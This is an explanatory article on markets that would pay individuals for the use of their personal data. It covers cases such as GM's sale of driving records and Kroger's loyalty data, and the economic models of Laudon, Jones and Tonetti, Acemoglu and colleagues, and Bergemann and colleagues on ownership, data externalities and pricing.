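# Markets that pay individuals for the use of their personal data

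## What a personal data market is and who is paid today

In a personal data market, individuals receive money, or another stated benefit, each time a third party uses data about them. These individuals are the sellers, and the buyers are companies, researchers or public bodies. Usually an intermediary, called the market-maker, collects the sellers' terms, sets prices for buyers and passes payments on. Scholars have proposed such markets since the 1990s, mostly because a large trade in personal data already exists and the people whom the data describe have almost no part in it.

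### A driver's record and a shopper's

In January 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, issued a complaint, *In the Matter of General Motors LLC*, about data collected from General Motors (GM) cars whose drivers had accepted the terms of OnStar, the company's service for directions and emergency calls. The FTC alleged that, from the moment a driver switched on the ignition, software in the car sent GM the car's position every three seconds, along with its speed, its heading and a number that linked the points of a single trip. GM came to run this software on about nine million vehicles. It licensed the data to Wejo, a British company that dealt in data from cars, and after Wejo's bankruptcy to Jacobs, a consulting firm. With GM's approval, Wejo and Jacobs licensed the data to others for uses such as planning roads, measuring the audience of outdoor advertising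 and choosing sites for shops.

Some drivers also joined Smart Driver, an OnStar feature that awarded badges for good driving. GM sent their names and records of their hard braking, late-night trips and speeds above 80 miles an hour to LexisNexis and Verisk, two companies that compile reports on consumers. Those companies paid GM about $20 million nationwide, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), and intended to earn it back by selling driver ratings to insurers.

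GM earned money from the record and the brokers had a product to sell, while the driver got badges. Some drivers also got a larger insurance bill, and one told GM's customer service, in a call that the FTC quoted, "I pay you, now you're making me pay more to my insurance company." GM has since agreed to pay $12.75 million in civil penalties, subject to court approval. The terms listed in the California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy, Consumers Must Be in the Driver's Seat* (2026) include deletion of old driving data and a five-year ban on selling such data to consumer reporting agencies, but no payment to drivers.

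Phone data can feed the same trade. Texas has sued the insurer Allstate, alleging that its subsidiary Arity paid app developers millions of dollars to build Allstate's tracking code into their apps, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Texas AG Brings First Ever Lawsuit Under a State Comprehensive Privacy Law* (2025). The alleged payments went to the developers, not to the phone users.

Shoppers do a little better, because loyalty cards give them discounts. The US supermarket chain Kroger studies what its cardholders buy and sells the resulting insights to the brands it stocks, according to NPR's *What Kroger is doing with data about customers in its loyalty program* (2023). The magazine Consumer Reports later found Kroger marketing its data to more than 50 companies, including a very large data broker, according to The Record's *Kroger using loyalty program to sell customer data*. Kroger's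 "precision marketing" arm brought in an estimated $527 million in one year, according to NewsChannel 5's *Consumer Reports look at the real prices of store loyalty programs*. Consumer Reports' *Inside Kroger's Secret Shopper Profiles* describes an Oregon shopper whose file was almost entirely wrong.

The shopper's discount is the same whether Kroger sells the record to nobody or to fifty companies, and the receipt does not show how much of the discount pays for data and how much rewards coming back to the store. The discount is a kind of payment, but this is not a personal data market in the full sense, in which the seller receives something for each use by a third party.

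### Four arrangements

People give up data on several quite different footings, and arguments about "getting paid for your data" often slide from one to another.

The most common payment for personal data is a free service. According to *Monetizing Your Personal Data* in Communications of the ACM, websites settled on this exchange in the mid-to-late 1990s, giving visitors free and more personalized content in return for a record of what they did. Neither side names a price, and people get the same service however much they reveal.

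In another arrangement, the firm that collects the data gives people cash or discounts in return. Loyalty cards work this way. *Extensions to the Theory of Markets and Privacy* (Laudon, 1997) gives the example of a 1990s website that paid people to read advertisements and disclose their preferences. People receive an identifiable benefit under this arrangement, but the firm alone sets the terms and keeps whatever it earns from later sales of the data.

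A market-maker changes that by selling on the individual's behalf. Several start-ups have tried this. They typically sort users into groups and credit them with cash or points when an advertiser buys access to a group.

Finally, some people do paid work that creates new data. They read sentences aloud so that a company can train speech-recognition software, or they grade a chatbot's answers. The pay is for their time and effort, much like a wage.

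The proposals and evidence below mainly concern payments by firms that collect data and sales arranged by market-makers. In both cases, the data usually already exist or are a by-product of ordinary life, so it is hard to say what price would be fair or workable. Paying people a wage to produce new data raises fewer of these problems.

### The concepts, with small examples

A person's *privacy valuation* is the smallest payment for which they would let a buyer use particular data in a particular way. Valuations differ widely between people. *A Market for Unbiased Private Data* (Aperjis and Huberman, 2012) gives an illustration in which some people would open their records for a few cents and others only for $10 or more. Valuations also depend on how the data will be used. A patient might let a hospital's researchers use a medical record for a dollar but refuse an insurer at any price. Valuations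 are hard to discover by asking, because people often do not know their own, and someone who hardly minds has a reason to pretend to care if that means being paid more.

Data are *nonrival*, meaning that many parties can use them at once without using them up. An advertiser and a road planner, for example, can both work from the same location record. A seller can therefore be paid many times for the same record. But a buyer who passes a copy to somebody else, as GM did, still has the record, so a seller who wants to be paid for every use has to control, or at least track, every copy.

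An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. *Markets and Privacy* (Laudon, 1993) uses the textbook example of a chemical factory whose fumes strip the paint from nearby cars. Because the factory does not pay for the damage, it sells its chemicals too cheaply and makes too many of them. Laudon thought that firms likewise used too much personal data because other people had to put up with the junk mail, the sales calls and the feeling of having lost control. The narrower term *data externality* means the effect of one person's sale of data on others whom the data also help to predict. If one of two sisters sells her genome, the buyer also learns a good deal about the other, who did not agree to the sale and is not paid.

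A sample is *unbiased* if every member of the group of interest had the same chance of being included. *Selection bias* is the error that arises when people who sell their data differ from those who do not. Suppose a drug company wants to know how many of 1,000 patients take their pills as prescribed. Half do, and would sell their records for ten cents each. The other half skip doses, are embarrassed about it, and want $10 each. If the company bought 200 records through a *reverse auction*, a sale in which sellers name prices and the buyer takes the lowest, it would pay $20 and conclude that every patient takes the pills. Buying 500 records would lead to the same conclusion, because the cheapest 500 all come from the half who take their pills. If the company instead picked 200 patients at random and offered each of them $10, it would pay $2,000 and get an answer close to the true 50 percent.

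The numbers are invented and the split is far too clean, but the same problem arises whenever the thing a buyer wants to measure also affects how much people mind revealing it. Most of the purchase designs researchers have developed are meant to get an answer close to the $2,000 one for less money.

One such attempt, the market that Aperjis and Huberman propose, relies on *risk aversion*, which is a preference for a certain payment over a gamble that pays the same or somewhat more on average. Someone who takes a sure $4 over a coin toss for $10 or nothing, which pays $5 on average, is risk-averse. Experiments have found this preference even when only a couple of dollars are at stake.

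### From Laudon's exchange to AI developers

Kenneth Laudon, a professor of information systems at New York University, was the first to set out the idea in detail. Later authors usually cite *Markets and privacy* (Laudon, 1996), but Laudon's 1993 paper had already described how such a market would work. Laudon read American law as giving ownership of personal information to whoever collected it, and wanted to give it to the individual instead, much as courts already let celebrities charge for the commercial use of their faces.

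Under Laudon's proposal, a firm could still use data for the purpose it had collected them for. MasterCard, for example, could check a customer's history before approving a purchase, but to sell that history to a credit bureau it would have to go through a National Information Market. Buyers there would bid for baskets of standard information on perhaps 1,000 people at a time. Each participant would have an account that received a share of each sale. The share would have a fixed minimum, because any invasion of privacy does some harm, and people could ask for more or stay out altogether. Since few people would want to manage such an account, Laudon expected "information fiduciaries" to appear, which would take deposits of information as banks take deposits of money and look for the best return. A tax on transfers would fund the system. People could call a telephone line to find out how a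 stranger had obtained information about them, such as their bank balance.

Laudon foresaw the complaint that the poor would sell their privacy while the rich kept theirs, and replied in part that prices would be too low to tempt many sellers. Such low prices conflict with the aim of compensating people, and a market with few sellers is likely to have severe selection bias. Firms objected that a name and address are worth nothing until somebody compiles them. Laudon answered in 1997 that a thief who repairs and repaints a stolen car has added value to it but still does not own it. Laudon's 1997 paper left open how anyone would price a person's information or track its uses over a year.

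*A market for secrets* (2001) addressed tracking and privacy. Eytan Adar and Bernardo Huberman, researchers at Hewlett-Packard, wrote it while Iceland was debating a plan to let one company, deCODE Genetics, sell access to a database of the whole population's medical records. In their design, each person's profile is an encrypted piece of software that a small electronic payment activates. An active profile searches for similar ones, and the group releases its combined statistics only when enough have been found, so the buyer cannot tell who contributed what. Adar and Huberman also suggested paying people in small grants of company stock when nobody can yet know what the data will be worth. Neither they nor Laudon explained how to set an appropriate price, a gap that Aperjis and Huberman pointed out in 2012.

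By then the question had reached a wider public. Facebook filed to sell shares in February 2012, and within seconds its users were commenting on the news. *Facebook IPO draws an array of user reaction in status updates* (Stevens, 2012) quotes one user who wished the company would "give all us Facebookers a little piece of that". In *Facebook users want their share* (Ryssdal, 2012), a radio interview, the *New York Times* reporter David Streitfeld said he thought the company's reported value of $75 billion had prompted the reaction by making people realize how much others were earning from their photographs and friendships.

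The Nation's *The Secret to Facebook's IPO Value* put Facebook's annual revenue at $3 billion and its users at 845 million. If Facebook had paid all of that revenue to its users, each would have received about $3.55 for the year. MIT Technology Review's *How A Private Data Market Could Ruin Facebook* nevertheless predicted that a social network that shared its earnings with users could take a significant part of the market, but none has displaced Facebook.

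Since about 2023, developers of AI models have become another large group of buyers. They want text, images and recordings for training, much of which ordinary people made, often on platforms they use for free. Because most of this material is work that people produced rather than a record of where they went or what they bought, it raises questions of copyright as well as privacy. As with other personal data, people disagree about whether the money should go to the platform that stores the material or to the people who made it.

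### What different kinds of evidence can answer

No single kind of evidence settles whether individuals should be paid for their data, or whether they could be. Economic models can show who would gain from payment and when the price of one person's data would collapse, if people and firms behave as the model assumes. For designs for buying data, proofs or simulations show what a buyer must spend to get an accurate answer, again under assumptions about the sellers. Experiments test some of those assumptions by measuring what people ask for their data and how those who sell differ from those who refuse, though usually for modest sums and with a researcher as the buyer. Operating markets show what companies have paid and how many people have joined. Legal decisions determine which offers a firm may make, but not whether anyone would want to accept them.

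## The economic case for paying individuals

Advocates of payment cite fairness, the harm from lost privacy, the waste when one firm keeps useful data to itself, and the better data that paid contributors might supply. One can accept one of these arguments and reject the rest. GM might owe its drivers a share of the brokers' $20 million even if paying them would not have changed how it used their records. Paying patients for their scans might lead to better medical software even if nobody had a moral claim to the money.

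### Fairness and the free service

*Europeans should be allowed to trade personal data* (Heidhues, Jacobson and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, bases the fairness argument on who captures the gains. It accepts that advertising based on personal data creates value, since somebody who has just searched for flights to Lisbon may be glad to hear from a hotel there. But it argues that almost all of that value goes to "gatekeepers", the European Union's term for large, economically important platforms. Users have little say because a platform puts all its data practices in one set of terms and there is no good substitute to move to.

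This argument rests on the premise that people have a right to control data about themselves. If they do, anyone who wants to use the data has to offer something in return, whether or not the person did any work to produce it. Someone who thinks a shopkeeper may freely remember what customers buy, and profit from it, will reject this premise however large the platforms' profits are.

Heidhues and colleagues argue that zero may be too high a price for services such as search, email, maps and photo sharing. Once the value of users' data is counted, they write, "the competitive price for digital platforms may well be negative". This answers the usual objection that users already receive these services free in return for their data. Suppose a platform spends $2 a month serving a user and earns $5 a month from advertisers because of that user's data. A rival with the same costs could offer the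 service free and pay the user $1 a month, another could pay $2, and competition would raise the payment to about $3. Credit-card companies already reward their customers in a somewhat similar way.

The reply holds only where data earn more than the service costs to run. Heidhues and colleagues concede that some businesses would lower the quality of their content if they could no longer take data freely, but they think the gatekeepers are far too profitable to do so. They do not estimate how far below zero the price would fall, and say that nobody yet knows how much data would trade at what price. A competing platform might also spend the $3 on a better service instead of paying users, because cash for signing up attracts people who open multiple accounts.

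### A price on lost privacy

A firm that takes records for nothing is like Laudon's chemical factory in that it will use them whenever it gains anything, however much this bothers the person concerned. Suppose a shop can earn five cents by selling a purchase record, and the customer would want fifty cents to accept the sale. If the shop can take the record for free, it sells, and the two together are 45 cents worse off. If it has to pay the customer for permission, it doesn't sell.

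Heidhues and colleagues consider it efficient when a trade fails to happen for this reason. They also favor letting people respond differently to the same offer. A member of the security forces may refuse to sell location data at a price a student would happily accept, whereas a uniform rule would treat them alike.

All this assumes that the payment goes to the people who bear the harm and is large enough to cover it. But a sale can also expose relatives and others who did not consent and are not paid. Even customers who agree to sell may not be fully compensated, because a firm usually offers one price to many people whose losses differ. *Privacy for Sale* (Dworczak, Perego and Veldkamp, 2026) shows when such a price compensates them.

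In one model, a monopolist sells a product to a consumer and may then sell the record of the purchase to a third party, such as an advertiser, who decides how intensively to use it. The model has three regimes. Under "data anarchy", the seller cannot credibly promise to keep the record private, so everyone who buys the product gives up privacy. Under a ban, nobody can sell records. Under a data market, the law enforces promises about records, so the seller can offer a private version of the product alongside a version that comes with permission to sell the data, and pay for that permission with a discount.

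How customers fare then depends largely on the privacy β, a term from Dworczak and colleagues. It is positive if the people who value the product most also lose most when somebody uses their data, and negative if they lose least. In a hypothetical example, one customer values a product at exactly its price of $10 and another values it at $30. The seller starts selling customers' records and cuts the price to $9 to keep the first customer, who loses $1 from the use of the data. The second customer also saves $1, and so ends up $2 worse off if the loss from the use of the data is $3, but 80 cents better off if it is only 20 cents.

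β could plausibly be positive where third parties use data to charge keen customers more, and negative where the people who value the product least are poor and lenders or insurers use the data to offer them worse terms.

Putting a price on data makes a firm count only the privacy loss of the customer who is about to leave, rather than everyone's. Every other customer gets the same discount, whether or not it suits them. Dworczak and colleagues prove that if β is positive but small, a data market leaves nobody worse off than anarchy would, although the customers who value the product most may prefer a ban. If β is negative, the market leaves nobody worse off than a ban would, although these customers may do even better under anarchy, which gives them the largest discounts.

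One worry about such a market is that a seller with market power will turn privacy into a luxury. Dworczak and colleagues derive a test for this. When β is positive, a data market leaves everyone at least as well off as a ban would if, and only if, the private version costs no more than the product would under the ban. If it costs more, people who value the product less gain from the market and people who value it more lose.

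In this model, a data market favors the poor if richer people tend to value the product more (a positive β). Laudon's critics feared that the poor would sell their privacy while the rich kept theirs. That is roughly what happens here, but the poorer customers come out ahead because the discount lets some of them buy a product they would otherwise go without.

### Jones and Tonetti on who should own data

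The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti gave a reason to want data used more widely, which neither fairness nor privacy provides. Their paper *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020) starts from the fact that data are nonrival, meaning that one party's use doesn't prevent another's. For example, software that recognizes skin cancer improves as it learns from more images. If each hospital keeps its images to itself, each ends up with software trained only on its own patients, although every hospital could technically train on all the images.

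Their model has a large number of firms, each with its own product. Every unit that a firm sells also generates one unit of data about its customers. A firm's output is

Y = D^η × L

where L is its labor, D is the data it uses, and η measures how much data matter. Jones and Tonetti set η at 0.06, so a firm that doubles its data gets about 4 percent more output from the same staff. The data can come from its own customers or, if other firms' data are for sale, from theirs. People like consumption and dislike having their data used. At the chosen settings, having all of one's data shared with every firm is as bad as losing 10 percent of one's consumption.

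If firms own the data, a carmaker such as Tesla will use everything it has on its own drivers, because using the data costs it nothing and the drivers' discomfort does not reduce its profits. This result depends partly on an assumption that Jones and Tonetti make to keep the algebra simple. They assume that shoppers do not move to firms that respect privacy, so a firm in the model loses no business by ignoring it.

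Tesla could also sell the data to Waymo and still have them. It would earn money, but Waymo's cars would improve, and Tesla might lose its market. In the model, a firm that sold all its data would face a 20 percent chance each year that a newcomer would displace it. That matters a great deal to the firm's owners but not to society, since the product survives under a new owner. Firms in the model therefore sell just 13 percent of their data.

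If drivers own the data instead, each can license the same record to Tesla and, separately, to an intermediary that bundles it with other people's and sells the bundle to every firm. Drivers don't mind which company makes the best car, so they don't share Tesla's worry about Waymo. They do dislike losing privacy, so they sell 49 percent of their data rather than all of it.

The best possible share, which balances privacy against the gain in output, is

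√( η / ((1 − η) × κ) )

where κ is the weight that people put on privacy. With η at 0.06 and κ at 0.20, this comes to about 56 percent. Consumers sell a little less than that because the price they get is too low. Firms with some monopoly power charge a markup on their products, and the markup leads them to value data at less than the data are worth to society.

In the last case, the government bans data sales to protect privacy, so each firm can learn only from its own customers. The table gives the results from the working-paper version, Jones and Tonetti (2019). A welfare figure of 0.925 means people are as well off as they would be in the best case with 7.5 percent less consumption.

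| Who controls the data | Share used by the firm that collected them | Share sold to other firms | Consumption per person | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 56% | 56% | 45.3 | 1 |
| Consumers own them | 49% | 49% | 44.7 | 0.995 |
| Firms own them | 100% | 13% | 40.7 | 0.925 |
| Sales banned | 100% | 0% | 22.4 | 0.396 |

In slides presented the following March, Jones and Tonetti (2020) put welfare at 0.989, 0.892 and 0.343 for the same three departures from the optimum. The ranking is the same, and the gap in sales is nearly the same. Firms sell roughly a quarter of what consumers would, a figure also given in the American Economic Association's *Open access* (2020), a summary of the published article. When Jones and Tonetti varied the weight on privacy and the fear of displacement, consumer ownership usually did better than firm ownership, and where it did worse, the difference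 was less than 1 percent. Firm ownership did best where firms had only a mild fear of rivals and happened to sell about the right amount.

### Three doubts about the model

The estimated loss from the ban is so large because, at these settings, the economy has about 100,000 firms, all of which can learn equally well from one another's data. A ban cuts each firm off from all the others, leaving it with roughly one fifty-thousandth of the data it had. Even with an η as small as 0.06, that halves output. If only ten firms could benefit from one another's data, the loss under the same formula would be around a tenth.

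It therefore matters how useful data are outside the firm that collected them. The Center for Growth and Opportunity, a US research center, argues that they often aren't useful elsewhere. It cites interviews in which New York University researchers asked engineers and executives whether they could build a competitor from exported Facebook data. The researchers concluded that this would be like rebuilding an office block from its furniture. When the casino company Caesars Entertainment went through bankruptcy, assessors valued its loyalty program at nearly $1 billion, but an ombudsman doubted that another company could fit the data into its own program.

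If outside data are useless, selling them widely brings no gain, and who owns them hardly affects output. Jones and Tonetti partly concede this, suggesting that their model fits a single industry, such as radiology or self-driving cars, better than a whole economy. Some data are useful across industries, though. GM's location records, for example, were useful to road planners, advertisers and retailers. The case for consumer ownership is strongest for such data.

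The next doubt rests on Ronald Coase's 1960 argument that if people can bargain freely and enforce their agreements, initial ownership determines who pays whom but not how a thing is used. Jones and Tonetti assume that this argument fails for data. In their model, consumers cannot commit to selling to only one firm, and firms cannot commit to not using the data they hold.

Suppose consumers could commit to selling their data to only one firm. Tesla would offer each driver a payment for exclusive access, and most drivers would accept, since one driver's record makes no noticeable difference to the quality of anyone's cars. Waymo would get nothing. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that such deals would reproduce the outcome under firm ownership, in which firms hoard data. Drivers would still be paid, which would preserve the fairness argument but not the efficiency argument. If Tesla and Waymo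 could also strike any deal that benefited everyone, data would spread widely whoever owned them at the start, and again ownership would affect only who received the money.

Jones and Tonetti defend the assumption by citing the many firms that have sold or used data against their public promises. This is good evidence about firms but weaker evidence about consumers, because a carmaker that writes the car's software can make sure the data goes nowhere else, whatever the driver has promised. Giving people ownership would probably have to come with a ban on exclusive deals. *The Economics of Ownership, Access and Trade in Digital Data* surveys the economics of property and reaches a related conclusion, that bargaining over who owns and may use data does not necessarily lead to the best result for society.

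Jones and Tonetti's model cannot predict what individuals would earn from their data. When consumers own the data, buyers in the model spend about 4.8 percent of national income on it, which in the United States would come to roughly $4,000 per person each year. That figure follows directly from the parameter η, which Jones and Tonetti chose based on what they call "a casual guess" that data account for no more than 5 percent of national income. They warn against reading the exercise as a formal calibration.

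The money would not be a windfall either, because firms in the model raise their prices by the same 4.8 percent, knowing that customers can sell the data that come with a purchase. Jones and Tonetti give the example of Teslas, which would cost more if Tesla no longer had the data to itself. People are better off because every firm's product improves, and they would gain from that even if the payments for data only offset the higher prices.

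The model shows that firms sell too little data, and that consumers would sell closer to the right amount, if data are useful across firms, firms fear their rivals, and nobody can buy exclusive access. In a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, Tonetti (2019) listed what was still unknown, including the size of privacy costs, the returns to having more data, and how ownership would affect the incentive to collect data. The last of these could matter a good deal, because in the model every purchase generates data automatically, whereas in practice somebody has to pay for the sensors.

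### Data as labor

The arguments so far concern who controls or profits from data that would exist with or without payment. Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues argue in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018) that payment would change the data themselves. One of them, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, had proposed paying people for their online contributions in *Who Owns the Future?* (2013). Another, the economist Glen Weyl, developed the idea with the lawyer Eric Posner in *Radical Markets* (2018).

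They complain that technology companies treat data like free land, there for whoever arrives first. The same group's Brookings commentary, *Should we treat data as labor?*, gives examples of how people produce this data, such as tagging a friend in a photograph or reviewing a barbershop. People can do these tasks carelessly or well, but they have no financial reason to do them well because they get the same free service either way. The group argues that workers respond to incentives, so paid contributors would supply better data.

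They blame market power for the lack of pay. A monopsony is a market with one or a few dominant buyers, who can hold the price down by buying less than they otherwise would. The group regards the big platforms as monopsonists in data, and the commentary mentions supporting estimates made with data from inside Microsoft. To counter this power, they propose stronger competition, new regulation and "data labor unions" that could bargain for users or call a strike.

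Payment can plausibly improve reviews, labels, translations and corrections, where care makes a difference, but most personal data do not come from anything resembling work. A phone records its owner's location whether or not the owner makes an effort, and a higher price would not make the record more accurate. Payment would do much less to improve location trails and purchase histories, so the case for paying for them has to rest on one of the other arguments.

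The group also wants to spread the income from AI. It argues that if machines take over a growing share of paid work, supplying data could give people whose occupations have disappeared both an income and a new source of meaning. The income would be worth having only if companies kept needing data from large numbers of ordinary people and were willing to pay each of them a noticeable amount.

Some evidence suggests that companies will keep needing more data. Posner and Weyl suggest that firms will keep developing new algorithms that use additional data, which would delay the point at which more data stop helping. Jones and Tonetti looked at image-recognition systems trained on between 10 million and 300 million pictures and found that each doubling reduced errors by about 6 percent, with no sign of leveling off in the larger of the two studies they used. But the same result suggests that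 individuals could not charge much, because a single photographer has little bargaining power if it takes another 150 million pictures to reduce errors by 6 percent.

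## Why the price of one person's data can fall towards zero

A photographer gains no bargaining power over an AI developer by withholding one picture out of millions. People who sell data about themselves can be in an even weaker position, because the buyer may already have inferred most of that data from other people's. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) examines how this affects prices and when it makes a data market worse than no market at all.

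### Leaked information

In their model, a platform tries to predict something about each of its users, such as how much they would pay for a holiday. Without data its guesses are off by some average squared error, and each record it buys helps it guess better. *Leaked information* about a user is the fall in this error:

I = squared error without data − squared error with the data bought

If the error falls from 1 to 0.4, the platform has gained 0.6 units of information about that user, regardless of whose records reduced the error. The user's own record might account for all of that gain or none of it.

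Each unit is worth 1 to the platform and costs the user v, which measures how much that user values privacy. Someone who sells at a price p therefore ends up with

p − v × I

Someone who refuses receives no payment but still loses v for every unit that other people's data reveal. Adding the platform's profit to all the users' payoffs cancels out the payments, and what remains is the total surplus:

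sum over all users of (1 − v) × I

A leak creates value if the person it concerns has v below 1 and destroys value if v is above 1. If people's data revealed nothing about anyone else, an ordinary market would produce only the leaks that create value. The platform would pay up to 1 per unit, so people with v below 1 would sell and the rest would keep their data.

### Two people with nearly the same data

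The simplest example has two users whose data are almost perfectly correlated. Suppose they are identical twins, Ana and Bea, and the data are their genomes. Ana values her privacy at 0.5 and Bea values hers at v. The platform makes each twin a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

Ana will sell, because 0.5 is less than the 1 that the information is worth to the platform. The platform then also knows almost everything about Bea's genome, so Bea has little left to protect and will sell for almost nothing. But once Bea sells, Ana is in the same position and can no longer get 0.5, so the platform gets both genomes for about zero.

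If v is 3 and one unit leaks about each twin, the total surplus is

(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 3) = 0.5 − 2 = −1.5

The platform gains 2, Ana loses 0.5 and Bea loses 3, for a total of −1.5, compared with 0 if there were no market. Anyone who looked only at the prices would conclude that neither twin cared about privacy, which is a reason for caution with any measured privacy valuation.

Trade isn't always harmful here. If Bea's v were 1.2, the total would be 0.3, and if her v were below 1, both leaks would create value. The twins would still get almost nothing, but the objection would then be to how the gains are divided.

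Most records are less exact than a genome. In the full model, each record is a noisy reading of the person it describes, and the price is

p = v × (I if the person sells − I if the person refuses)

Suppose the noise is as large as the differences between people. One record then leaks half a unit about its owner. Two records from perfectly similar people leak two thirds of a unit about each of them, so the second record adds only a sixth of a unit, and the price per person falls from v/2 to v/6. With ten such people, the price is v/110 each. The platform therefore pays less in total for all ten records (v/11) than it would for one record alone (v/2).

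These prices depend on the assumption that when the same offer could lead people either to sell or to refuse, depending on what they expect others to do, the platform gets the outcome it prefers. Suppose two perfectly similar people both have a v of 3, and the platform offers each of them 0.5. Someone who expects the other to sell loses 1.5 whether or not they sell too, so they have no reason to refuse. But if both refused, neither would lose anything, so the same offer could also lead both to refuse.

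With only two people, the result depends on this assumption. To be sure of getting both records, the platform would have to pay one person 1.5 and then the other 0.5, but it would earn only 1.33 from the two records. With ten people, the assumption is unnecessary, because the platform could buy the records one after another, at a lower price each time, for a total of about 2.7 and earn about 9.1 from them.

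### When closing the market helps

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the outcome is efficient if the data of everyone with v above 1 are unrelated to anyone else's. The people who sell may still drive down each other's prices, but their data reveal nothing about those who want to stay private. If a private person's data are related to those of someone willing to sell, the outcome is inefficient once the private person's v is high enough. The private person then either loses privacy without being paid or gives up and sells too.

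An inefficient market can still be better than none. Closing it is certain to raise total surplus if the harm to private people, counting only leaks from those who would sell anyway, exceeds the most that everyone else could gain. For example, suppose there are two communities of ten people, with a v of 0.9 for everyone in one and 3 for everyone in the other. If the correlation between people's data is 0.05 within each community, a correlation of about 0.11 between the communities is enough to make the market harmful. At that level, one person's data account for only about 1 percent of the variation in the data of someone in the other community.

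The example favors closing the market, because the willing sellers create a surplus of only 0.1 per unit. But it does show that weak resemblances between people can add up. Too much data changes hands in the example, mainly because sellers expose other people. Jones and Tonetti's model has the opposite result, mainly because firms hoard useful data.

How far the argument applies depends on what people dislike about losing privacy. In the model, Bea minds an accurate guess based on Ana's genome exactly as much as she would mind the platform reading her own. That seems about right for an insurer's estimate of her health, since the premium is the same either way. It is less convincing for private messages. Many people would hate to have a stranger read theirs, even if a statistician could have guessed everything the stranger learned. To the extent that people object to the reading itself, other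 people's sales harm them less, and their own data loses less of its price.

### Why competition doesn't cure it

Competition between platforms can help sellers somewhat without making the market efficient, as Acemoglu and colleagues find when they add a second platform to their model. Users in this version also benefit from being on the same platform as other people. A rival can attract some users because it has fewer people like them whose data would give away information about them. Each record then reveals more new information, so payments may rise, but users miss out on the benefits of being together. Total welfare can therefore be lower than under a monopoly. If the benefits of being together are large enough, though, the threat that everyone will leave can support the best outcome.

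Data are also nonrival, so a person can sell the same record to two intermediaries. If both pay well for it, they will then compete to resell it. Ichihashi's *Competing Data Intermediaries* shows that intermediaries foresee this and offer little. If the firms that buy the data from them use it to extract more money from consumers, competing intermediaries can sustain the same outcome as a monopoly.

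### What happens as the number of users grows

In Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020), in *The Economics of Social Data*, the loss of privacy has a specific cause. An intermediary buys data from consumers and sells them to a producer, who uses them to set prices. What each consumer would pay has a common part, which might rise and fall with fashion, and a personal part. The intermediary pays each consumer

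3/8 × (G with everyone's data − G without this consumer's data)

where G measures how much of the variation in what consumers would pay the data explain.

The intermediary can sell the producer identified records, which let the producer charge each person a different price, or anonymous records, which only help the producer track overall demand. With anonymous records, the payment to each person approaches zero as the number of consumers grows. Total payments stay below a fixed ceiling, while the intermediary's profit grows in proportion to the number of consumers. With identified records, the payment to each person stays above zero, because no one else's data can reveal what is particular to that person.

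The formulas give the following amounts per consumer in a very large market where people know their own tastes exactly and the common part accounts for half of the variation. The amounts are in cents only to set a scale.

| Per consumer | Identified records | Anonymous records |
|---|---|---|
| Producer pays intermediary | 25 cents | 12.5 cents |
| Intermediary pays consumer | 18.75 cents | about 0 |
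| Intermediary keeps | 6.25 cents | 12.5 cents |
| Consumer loses through pricing | 37.5 cents | 18.75 cents |
| Consumer's net loss | 18.75 cents | 18.75 cents |

The intermediary chooses anonymous records because they earn it twice as much as identified ones. Consumers are equally badly off either way. The 18.75 cents each gets for an identified record covers only the extra harm done by that record, and nobody compensates them for what the producer learns from everyone else's. A data market that pays people noticeable sums may therefore leave them no better off than one that pays them nothing. Bergemann and colleagues conclude that giving people control over their own data is not enough to make the use of information efficient.

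Sharing personal data can also benefit others. Suppose patients have unrelated needs for a treatment but all misjudge its risks in the same way. Pooling their records would reveal the shared mistake and help each of them choose better. In the model, an intermediary cannot make money from this because one patient's record doesn't help it predict another's needs, so each record stays expensive. The market can therefore fail to collect useful data of this kind, even while it collects too much of another.

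### Taxes

A tax on data sales could make platforms account for the harm to third parties. Acemoglu and colleagues show that the best outcome would come from a separate tax for each person, set at zero for people who ought to sell and prohibitively high for those whose data expose others too much. They call such taxes impractical. To set them, the government would need to know how much each person values privacy and how closely their data resemble everyone else's.

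A uniform tax is easier to run but much cruder. In the twins' example, the platform could buy only Ana's genome for 0.5 and get information about both twins that is worth 2 to it, so the tax would have to exceed 1.5 to stop the sale. The same tax would also stop a sale by twins who both had a v of 0.5, which would create a surplus of 1. A uniform tax is sure to help only if the market as a whole does harm and the tax is high enough to shut it down.

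Governments may want a data tax for other reasons. *Defining the goal of a data tax* (Parsons, 2025) separates the aim of reducing data collection from that of raising money to redistribute. The two aims partly conflict, because a tax that prevents a sale raises no money from it.

### A mediator and a right to refuse

Acemoglu and colleagues prefer a method they call *decorrelation*. Everyone gives their data to a trusted mediator, including people who don't want to sell. The mediator uses the refusers' data to remove from the sellers' records whatever would help predict the refusers, and passes only the altered records to the platform. Refusers then lose no privacy, so other people's sales no longer lower the price a seller will accept, and the platform must pay each seller enough to cover their whole privacy loss. Ana would want 0.5 and Bea 3. The platform would not pay 3.5 for information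 worth 2, so no sale would take place and the twins would avoid the loss of 1.5.

In their analysis, the platform also learns as much as before about those who sell. This can't be true when a seller closely resembles a refuser. Anything that still described Ana's genome would also describe Bea's, so a mediator who protected Bea would have almost nothing of Ana's left to sell. Even at a correlation of 0.9 between two people, at most 19 percent of the variation in the seller's data is unrelated to the refuser's. Decorrelation protects people well, but it can remove much of the value of a willing seller's data.

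The scheme also requires the people who care most about privacy to hand their data to a central mediator. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that it works only if the mediator is fully reliable, and leave open whether people would trust one. They suggest that a simpler version could remove the resemblance between broad groups instead of between individuals.

Another approach lets data circulate but gives people a say over how firms use it. *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* (Sun, 2026) studies a retailer that shares customer data with a second seller, such as an insurer. Suppose customers value a policy at either $3 or $1. The insurer expects to earn more by charging $3 whenever it thinks the chance of facing a $3 customer is above one third. Another shopper's record can therefore raise a customer's price from $1 to $3 by moving the insurer's estimate from 30 to 36 percent,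 or lower it from $3 to $1 by moving the estimate from 36 to 30 percent.

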